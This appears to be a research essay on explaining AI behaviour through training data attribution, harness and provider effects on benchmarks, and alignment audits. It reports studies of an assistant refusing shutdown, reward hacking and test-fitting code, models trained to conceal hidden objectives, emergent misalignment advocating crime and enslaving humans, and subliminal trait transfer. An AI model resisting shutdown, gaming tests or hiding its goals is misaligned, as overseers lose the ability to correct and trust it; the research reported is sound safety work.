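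He also suggests a more modest rule that would require developers to explain every failure after it happened. A developer that could account for all its past failures might understand its models well enough to prevent a catastrophe. The rule works only if people can recover from the early failures.

Hubinger also suggests testing whether a developer can get rid of a bad behaviour just by removing training data, without adding examples of good behaviour. Success would be evidence that the developer knew what the model had learned from its data. He concedes that doing this literally would be too expensive for the largest models, because it would mean training them again.

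## What does the training data explain?

Retraining a model without part of its data is the most direct way to find out what that part contributed. People who can't afford to retrain can read descriptions of the data, search it, or estimate its effects mathematically.

Suppose the engineer with the faulty coding assistant learns that its training data included thousands of worked examples from bond trading, where one common convention treats every month as having 30 days. She already suspects the assistant does the same, so she now has a likely source for the habit. The convention also treats a year as 360 days, so she can test whether the assistant also makes mistakes over whole years.

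The training data would also show her how many of the 180 correct answers the assistant might have recalled rather than worked out, which she can't tell from its score.

### What developers disclose

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. A datasheet answers standard questions about why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. The engineer could have learned about the bond trading examples from a datasheet. Its writer would probably not have mentioned the 30-day months, because they would have had no reason to think the 30-day months mattered.

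For many models, outsiders know much less about the training data than a datasheet would tell them. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) note that the training text of modern language models is often proprietary. This is true even of many open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) wanted to trace the behaviour of four such models from Meta, Alibaba and Google to its sources. They had to search a substitute collection of web pages because the real training data was not public.

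The OLMo models are an exception because the Allen Institute for AI publishes all their training data. The institute trained OLMo-2-32B-Instruct on text in three stages.

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, on general text | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training, on a smaller selection | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training, on how to respond to users | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

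Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 26,000 years to read the training data, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token. So even when the data is open, people need software to find the parts that matter.

### Searching for the same words

OLMoTrace is a search tool that finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. It uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To look up a phrase, the program finds where it would fall in that order. If the phrase isn't there, one of the two neighbouring entries starts with the longest opening part of the phrase that appears anywhere in the data. The program therefore needs only one lookup for each starting point in the answer to find all the longest matches. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. The program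 then keeps the matches that are long or contain unusual words, and shows up to ten documents for each.

In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a counting problem from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one step of the solution, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, word for word in the post-training data. The model may have recalled that step, but it still had to select the right calculation for the problem. If the entire solution had been in the data, recall would have been a much more likely explanation for the correct answer.

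Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The model might have written the same words without seeing the document. The lack of a match is also weak evidence that a text had no influence, because a model can learn from a text and then express it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace was bad at tracing longer pieces of code after the variables were renamed, because each new name interrupts the match.

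### Estimating the effect of one example

Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how a model's output would change if one example were added to its training data. This is a form of training data attribution, and unlike a search it doesn't require the example and the output to share any words. The formula is:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, z for the training example and f for the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the example. It is easiest to read the formula from right to left:

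- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the example's loss, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise that loss. Training pushes the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves as the weights change. Its inverse converts the push into a movement. The weights move further in directions where moving them does little harm to the model's predictions on the rest of the data.
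- ∇f(θ) is the gradient of the output, which converts the movement of the weights into a change in the output.

Multiplying the result by 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, gives the estimated effect of adding one copy of z.

For instance, suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is its prediction of how many days any patient will stay in hospital. Its loss on a patient who stayed y days is ½(θ − y)². Training on three patients who stayed 2, 4 and 6 days sets θ to their average, 4. If a fourth patient stayed 10 days, the gradient of the loss on that patient is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the output is also 1 because the output is θ itself. The influence of adding the fourth patient is therefore 6, and dividing by the three original patients gives a predicted rise of 2 days.

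Retraining on all four patients gives an average of 5.5 days, a rise of only 1.5. The formula overestimates the rise because it assumes the prediction keeps changing at its initial rate as the new patient's weight in the data grows. With 1,000 patients who stayed 4 days on average, the formula predicts a rise of 0.006 days and retraining gives 0.005994, so the error almost disappears when one example is a tiny part of the data.

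The calculation is much harder for language models, because the Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made it feasible by treating the model's layers as independent and approximating each layer's part of the Hessian using much smaller matrices. It also left out some of the weights.

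The formula also assumes that training has found a single best setting of the weights. In practice, developers stop training before that point, and many settings would do equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimated only how the model would change if it learned the example while its weights and other outputs stayed close to what they were. They could search only a fraction of the training data. For each question, they scanned at least ten million sequences of 512 tokens, which would be about 0.1% of OLMo's data.

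### From shared words to shared ideas

The most interesting finding was that the influential training text changes as models get bigger. One question, from GSM8K, asked how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. For a model with 810 million weights, one of the most influential texts shared the word "clips" with the question but was about a lawsuit over the clips that hold up an elevator. For a model with 52 billion weights, one was a passage that worked out the average number of friends in a group, using the kind of step-by-step arithmetic the question requires. This gives evidence about the models' skill that we couldn't get by only checking whether their answers were right.

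In another case, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the training text that most influenced this response was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. It could still be harmful, but testers can use this finding to choose what to try next, namely other situations in which fictional computers behave badly.

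The researchers found no clear cases of copying from the training data, except when they deliberately asked for famous passages such as the Gettysburg Address. For the questions they plotted, a single training sequence rarely raised the probability of an answer by more than about 10%. Word order also mattered. Texts that mentioned the first President of the United States and then George Washington influenced the model's ability to complete the sentence "The first President of the United States was", but texts with the two phrases in reverse order had almost no influence. A tester could also use this by asking for facts in the opposite order from the usual one.

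These results apply to pre-trained models. Grosse and colleagues took many of their questions from conversations with a finished assistant, but that assistant was larger than any model they analysed and had gone through further training. Their method shows why the assistant could have given an answer, but not why later training led it to give that one.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Later tests of influence functions have been discouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that they performed poorly in most settings. This was partly due to approximation error, but a deeper problem was that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers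 changed the data.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with small models. They trained one model on the full data and a second on the same data without any sentences they could find that had a certain property, such as a reflexive like "himself". If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it must have learned this from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

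The share was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives and at most 35% for facts. An ordinary keyword search reached 100% on reflexives. For facts in Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, for example Paris but not France.

Some of these apparent misses may be correct. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Facts are even harder to trace to their sources in the training data. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the Wikipedia sentences that connected the two halves of each fact the model had learned, its accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Their filter will have missed some sentences, and removing one fact sometimes helped with another by eliminating a competing wrong answer. But the model had probably also learned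 many facts indirectly, from sentences that never stated them. For those facts, there may be no particular example that taught the model.

A list of influential examples is therefore more useful for finding possible causes than for confirming them. The engineer could use such a list to find the bond trading examples, but she would still have to train a small model with and without them to see whether they caused the error.

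### Narrow training with broad effects

Someone who has read every training example may still be unable to predict what a model will learn from them. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

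Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and added controls. They wrote good and bad answers to the same requests in areas like health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on the bad answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on the good ones did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

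Vetter and colleagues measured the effect in their four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each one on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another model graded between 16.7% and 35% of the answers as misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good answers in the same fields. Eight questions are not many, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates, from 26.8% to 34.5%, on 168 questions outside the fields used in training.

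One explanation, from *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. But OpenAI's experiments suggest that this can't fully explain the misalignment. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas, but it became broadly misaligned only after they trained it on bad advice. If a lack of safety training were enough, the model should have been broadly misaligned from the start.

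"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" gives a better explanation, based on what changed inside the model. A sparse autoencoder identified a "toxic persona" feature that was more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them less misaligned. On this account, the model had already learned to represent malicious characters in pre-training, and training on bad advice led it to behave like one.

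Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origins of similar features. The documents that activated them most were often about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A document can therefore activate a feature strongly without reliably changing the behaviour of a model trained on it.

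The difference could be due to the question-and-answer format or to the machine-written wording. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some evidence that the wording is not the only cause. Fine-tuning models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum also caused broad misalignment. The lowest-rated answers had a stronger effect, but even the highest-rated ones caused some misalignment. Since good chemistry answers don't show a model a malicious character to imitate, erosion of earlier training may explain part of their effect.

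After fine-tuning, a narrow test can miss changes outside the area it covers. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own code will naturally test it on code, but those tests would not reveal whether the model had started giving dangerous medical advice. The firm should also repeat the broad safety tests, even if nothing in the new data looks related to safety.

A description of the training data is also incomplete if it omits the order of training. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 good examples after the insecure code was enough to suppress the misalignment the code had caused. A stage's share of the tokens is also a poor measure of its importance. Post-training accounts for only about 0.03% of OLMo's tokens, but it still contains 1.7 million documents, hundreds of times as many as the insecure code dataset.

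### A preference hidden in numbers

Insecure code at least looks suspicious to an expert. In the same year, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data in which people would see no sign of it. They called this subliminal learning.

In the procedure that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes, researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

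The lists carry a signal because the teacher's instructions slightly change which digits it picks. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect disappeared when the student's training skipped the points where the teacher and the student would have chosen differently. A human reader would not notice those digits, and a keyword search for "cat" would find nothing.

However, the effect is fragile. In the open-weight models that Nief and colleagues studied, it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. The effect was strongest when the correction was neither too simple nor too complex, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They could not check whether this also explains the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

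The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The system prompt used in training identified the student as ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers about animals mentioned wolves. When the prompt correctly identified it as Qwen, 0.9% did.

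## How much of a result is due to the software around the model?

The wolf-loving student had the same weights in both tests, so its answers changed only because its instructions did. Explaining what a system does therefore requires looking beyond the model and its training data. A deployed system can include all of these other parts:

| Part | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Instructions | What job the model does and which rules it follows |
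| Harness | How the model's output becomes actions, which error messages it receives, and when it has to stop |
| Tools | Which tasks are possible, and which errors come from outside the model |
| Memory | How much of its earlier work the model can still use |
| Filters | Which requests reach the model and which answers reach the user |
| Other models | Who checks, summarises or takes over part of the work |
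| Provider | The length limits, settings and reliability of the service that runs the model |

Some changes to the software around the model have very little effect. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that an open-weight OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, under different prompts and randomness settings. Chance alone could explain a difference of that size.

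Instructions may also need to be strict to have an effect. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to choose training data for another model. The agents mostly made small adjustments to one strategy, even when they had a list of alternatives and some research papers to consult. They began trying different strategies when the instructions required them to cite and adapt a published method in every round.

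### The same model with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

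| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Reasoning effort made a big difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores that close to 100% have little room to improve.

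OpenAI had already found a likely cause when working with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest that the harness affects the score.

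ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models from different developers under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with its developer's own features. The second score is more relevant to a firm that plans to use those features.

It is a mistake to compare two models using scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on that same harness, 62.7%. That is still a gain of about 55 points, but the reports had credited the new model with 92.

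### Separating the model from the harness

Testing one model with two harnesses does not show whether the better harness would help other models as much. To find that out, we need at least two models and two harnesses. In this invented example, models A and B each take the same test with both harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 | 61 |
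| Average | 55 | 66 | 60.5 |

The model effect is the difference between the models' averages, which is 1 point in B's favour. The harness effect is the difference between the harnesses' averages, which is 11 points. But switching to harness 2 adds 20 points for A and only 2 for B. The interaction is the difference between those gains:

(70 − 50) − (62 − 60) = 18 points

The ranking also reverses between harnesses, with B ahead by 10 points on harness 1 and A ahead by 8 on harness 2. A buyer who knew only the average score for each model and each harness would choose model B with harness 2, which scores 62, over model A with harness 2, which scores 70.

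Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use a general version of this calculation:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α is how far the model's average is from μ, and β is how far the harness's average is from μ. The interaction γ is what remains of the pair's average score after subtracting these three, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. For model A with harness 2, μ is 60.5, α is −0.5 and β is 5.5, which add up to 65.5. The actual score is 70, so γ is 4.5.

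We can compare the sizes of these effects by squaring each one and adding up the squares over all the scores. In the example, the total is 1 for the model, 121 for the harness and 81 for the interaction. The harness and the interaction together account for 202/203 of the variation, or 99.5%.

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models with five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials, and repeated everything three times. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Changing the harness usually affected how often a model produced an answer more than it affected the model's scores on the questions it answered with every harness.

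The share of a result due to the software depends on which models are compared, so neither 99.5% nor a quarter is a general answer. The share is high in the invented example because A and B are almost equally good on average. Adding a third model that scored close to zero with both harnesses would make the share due to the model much larger, although the software would matter just as much to A. Estimates for individual pairs of model and harness also depend on which models are included. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), leaving out one model reduced the estimated interaction between GLM-5.3-Flash and a harness called Goose from 4.6 points to 1.9.

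### How large are the effects in practice?

Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Differences this large can easily change which model looks best.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, report a reversal much like the invented one. They tested several models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. These are the results for two models and two harnesses, OpenHands and PI:

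| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |

Moving from OpenHands to PI lowered Claude's score by 27 points and raised GPT's by 11, an interaction of 38 points. With 63 tasks and one counted attempt at each, the interaction's standard error is about 12 points if the four results are independent. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole interaction, although this was the most striking pair of harnesses for these two models. The reversal is less certain, because Claude led by only five tasks in OpenHands, which could easily be luck.

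A buyer also could not rely on the developer's own harness being the best one. Anthropic's Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, but OpenAI's Codex was not the best for GPT on any of them.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, are more sceptical. They point out that most comparisons of harnesses rely on a single run, although ten runs of an unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. They therefore tested seven models with three harnesses on 45 of the benchmark's hardest tasks, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. Across many pairs of runs, repeating a run switched a median of 13% of the tasks between pass and fail. Changing the harness also switched a median of 13%, and changing the model switched 26%.

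No harness was best on average, but some combinations of model and harness differed by more than chance easily explains. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse with a harness called OpenCode than with the other two. In 34 attempts, it hit the reply length limit and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue, and 33 of those attempts failed. Yet on the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better with OpenCode than with one of the others.

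These results are compatible with Li and colleagues', because in both the best harness depends on the model. Averaging over models can hide this. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses, but its calculation leaves out interactions between model and harness. If we analyzed the Claude and GPT results above the same way, we would conclude that PI is 8 points worse than OpenHands. That is wrong for both models, since Claude scored 27 points lower with PI and GPT scored 11 points higher.

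I would therefore trust a large model effect more than a general claim that one harness is better. A firm that has chosen its model should compare harnesses by running each one with that model on the firm's own work, at least twice. Harnesses with the same scores may still differ in cost. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another.

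The software around a model can affect its conduct as well as its skill. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models complied with banking rules. With a harness that added a reviewer, Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly and ranked first. When it could find the bank's policy only by searching, it handled 82.1% correctly and ranked last. The harness clearly affected this model's results, but the evidence that harnesses affect the four models differently was only suggestive (p = 0.07). A regulator who wants to know how often a model breaks the rules therefore also needs to know how the model gets access to them.

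### When the harness does the thinking

A harness can also do part of a task itself. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to build harnesses that would help another model answer questions about what people believe and want. The builders could practise on 5% of the questions and could not see the rest. In 57 of the 72 runs, the model receiving help was GPT-5.4-mini, whose average accuracy rose from 0.488 without a harness to 0.763 with one. The best harness raised it to 0.912, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without help.

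Most of the builders were stronger models, but GPT-5.4-mini also built harnesses for itself and gained 0.193, so much of the improvement may have come from studying the test rather than from a stronger model's ability. All 57 harnesses enforced the required answer format, and 31 included code that solved some questions by fixed rules. On BigToM, one of the four tests, the rules were simple enough that the best harnesses answered every question correctly.

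A harness that makes up for one model's weaknesses can hurt the performance of a model that doesn't have them. Gemini-3.5-flash, which started at 0.761, gained only 0.110 on average and scored slightly lower on two of the tests.

These scores are fair measures of the systems, but they should not count as evidence that GPT-5.4-mini had become better at understanding people. If a program answers the BigToM questions by rule, a hospital cannot use a high score to predict whether the system will notice that a patient has misunderstood a letter. Looking inside the model would not explain the answers either, because a program outside the model produced them.

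### Who runs the model

Many companies charge to run the same open-weight model. Epoch AI tested whether the choice of provider affects a model's score by running GLM-4.6 through 15 providers on GPQA Diamond. Scores ranged from about 80% with the best providers to below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which took the figures from Epoch AI's chart.

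The model scored about half as high on science questions through some providers as through others because of problems with the service, not differences in its knowledge. Some providers rejected requests when they received too many, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. Some set a lower limit on the length of answers than they had advertised. For this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. It normally resolves such errors before publishing a score, so its published results should vary less. But a hospital using the model to write letters would also be affected by failed requests, so the lower score may be more realistic for its purposes.

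The interface a program uses to connect to a model's provider can also affect the score. MiniMax reported that one of its models scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer service, through MiniMax's own interface than through a standard one. Tau-bench also uses a second model to play the customer, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of that model can noticeably change the score.

### Why testing each part is not enough

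With so many parts, it is tempting to test each one separately and approve the system if they all pass. Suppose a hospital's letter-writing system has five parts, which find the patient's record, work out dates, draft the letter, check it against hospital rules and put it in the right format. Each part works 95% of the time, and a letter is correct only if all five work. If the failures are independent, the share of correct letters is

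0.95⁵ = 0.77

So 23% of the letters will have something wrong with them, although every part passed its test with 95%.

If the failures are not independent, the result can be better or worse. The system gets 95% of the letters right if all five parts fail on the same difficult letters, and 75% if no two parts fail on the same letter, because the five 5% failure rates then add up to 25%. The result has to be between 75% and 95% as long as each part works as well in the system as it did alone.

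A part may perform worse in the full system than it did in its own test. Testers may have given the drafting model complete records, while the search tool in the real system sometimes leaves out a page. If this reduces the drafting model's success rate to 80%, the share of correct letters falls to 0.95⁴ × 0.80, or about 65%. Parts can also correct each other's errors. Adding a reviewer that repairs half of the bad letters, without spoiling any good ones, would raise the original 77% to about 89%.

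Li and colleagues found cases of both kinds by reading records of the agents' work. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action, which is a sensible way to save money. But Kimi K3 often tried to edit a file without supplying the new text, and it sometimes took several attempts to correct the mistake. OpenHands stopped 55 runs for repetition, 48 of them for this mistake, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. It stopped one run after Kimi had designed a solution but before it had written any code. The same design passed with two other harnesses.

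PI lets commands run without a time limit unless the model sets one. In 34 runs, a command never finished and the agent waited until its time ran out. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands, which may be one reason it did so well with PI. By contrast, a harness called openJiuwen asked models to continue when a reply was too long. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

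Testing whole systems would catch these problems, but there are many possible systems. If each of five parts comes in three versions, there are 243 combinations. A firm can test the one it uses, but the next update will change it. To predict what the update will do, the firm needs to know how the parts affect each other.

### Explaining a whole system

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations of a model leave out much of what someone investigating a failure needs to know. In a system of several agents, for example, an account of the features inside one model doesn't show which agent divided up the task, which memories it stored or ignored, or whether another agent misunderstood a message.

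They give three reasons why explaining each part separately does not solve the problem. The explanations come in different forms, such as a map of important pixels for one part and a log of actions for another, with no common scale for comparing them. An error may not cause a failure until several steps later. And when a system serves many users at once, it can be hard to tell which of thousands of records belong to the failure.

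The delay between an error and its effects is probably the most serious of these problems. Suppose the coding assistant writes a note on Monday that every month has 30 days, and uses the note on Thursday to calculate a deadline. The engineer could examine the model's activity on Thursday and correctly find that it relied on the note, but she would have to go back to Monday to find out why the note was wrong.

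Zhu and colleagues also explain why SHAP, a standard method of assigning credit, works badly here. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a result by comparing results across different combinations of inputs. For a system with five parts, it would have to consider 2⁵, or 32, combinations of parts. Most of them would not work, because a system that can't read its input can't reason about it.

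This objection applies to parts that a system cannot work without, but other parts can be switched off or replaced. Wang and colleagues built a simple harness that let them switch off planning, summaries of old messages, or direct access to tools, one at a time. They found that hiding the tools behind a search function, which is supposed to save space, could instead use more text or reduce accuracy.

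Zhu and colleagues propose changes in three areas:

- Developers should build open-source tools that monitor whole systems and trace causes over many steps.
- Researchers should judge explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately they describe a model's internals.
- Regulators should require evidence about sequences of decisions and coordination between agents, instead of approving each part separately.

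Zhu and colleagues report no experiments that test these proposals. Their claim that some failures of a system cannot be reduced to explanations of its parts is also stronger than their argument supports. Li and colleagues explained how Kimi and OpenHands failed together by describing what each one did and reading the records in order. This was easier because they could compare the same model on the same task with different harnesses, and they had automatic tests to show which runs had succeeded. It would be much harder to explain a failure involving hundreds of agents that exchange messages, like the attack on Hugging Face.

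Zhu and colleagues suggest testing new methods on artificial systems with deliberate faults. For example, researchers could give one agent a date tool that treats every month as 30 days long, let several other agents use that agent's results, and ask investigators to find the cause of a missed deadline. All the investigators would have the ordinary records, but only half would also have the new method. If that half did not find the faulty tool more often or more quickly than the others, the method would have failed by the standard Zhu and colleagues propose.

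## Does mixing kinds of evidence work better than adding tests?

The engineer with the faulty coding assistant could combine tests with feature swaps inside the model, records of its work and a search of its training data. Combining them may help because each kind of evidence can catch faults the others miss.

### What another test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose 5% of models have a certain hidden flaw. A sound model always passes a test for it, and a flawed model passes half the time. After one pass, the chance that the model is flawed is

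P(flaw | pass) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1) = 2.6%

If a model passes ten independent tests of this kind, 0.5 becomes 0.5¹⁰ and the chance that it is flawed falls to about 0.005%. But if the tests repeat one another, so that a flawed model that passes one passes them all, the chance is still 2.6%. Correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging scores in the same way.

Real tests fall somewhere in between. Suppose the ten tests are independent for most flawed models, but one flawed model in ten recognises tests and passes every one. A flawed model's chance of passing all ten is then

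0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.101

A model that passes ten tests now has a 0.53% chance of being flawed, about a hundred times higher than 0.005%. An eleventh test of the same kind would leave the chance at 0.53%, but a different kind of check that caught half of the models that recognise tests would cut it to 0.26%.

This calculation assumes that sound models never fail a test, but many methods raise false alarms. If a tool flags 80% of flawed models and 30% of sound ones, a flag raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to only 12%.

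### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can test whether auditors detect hidden flaws by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective that involved reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the scores were meant to reward. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of auditors found it.

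Four teams are too few to show which evidence led to success, and a team that knows the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes using AI agents instead, which can start afresh each time. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, often because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

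Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to winning the game. In one investigation, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. The two kinds of evidence served different purposes, which fits Neel Nanda's view that internal tools are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. But Anthropic also used this game to develop its agents, so they may do worse on other models.

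### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on many more models. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one copy gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy.

They implanted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour and others on 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

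The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results, averaged over all the models:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
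| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of Petri's conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of the model's reply. The helper is another model that writes many varied prompts for these tools. Honesty steering changes the model's activations to make it more honest, but often led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

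The five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

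One of Sheshadri and colleagues' main findings is a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce the right clue without helping the agent that is investigating the model. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only fitted the test cases. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a relevant clue by finding features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Agents also ignored some tools, and never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

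Extra evidence can also distract an investigator. In 41 of 64 runs, agents with the Petri records found the habit of deferring to users who are wrong, compared with 17 without the records. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the records. When the agent read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri.

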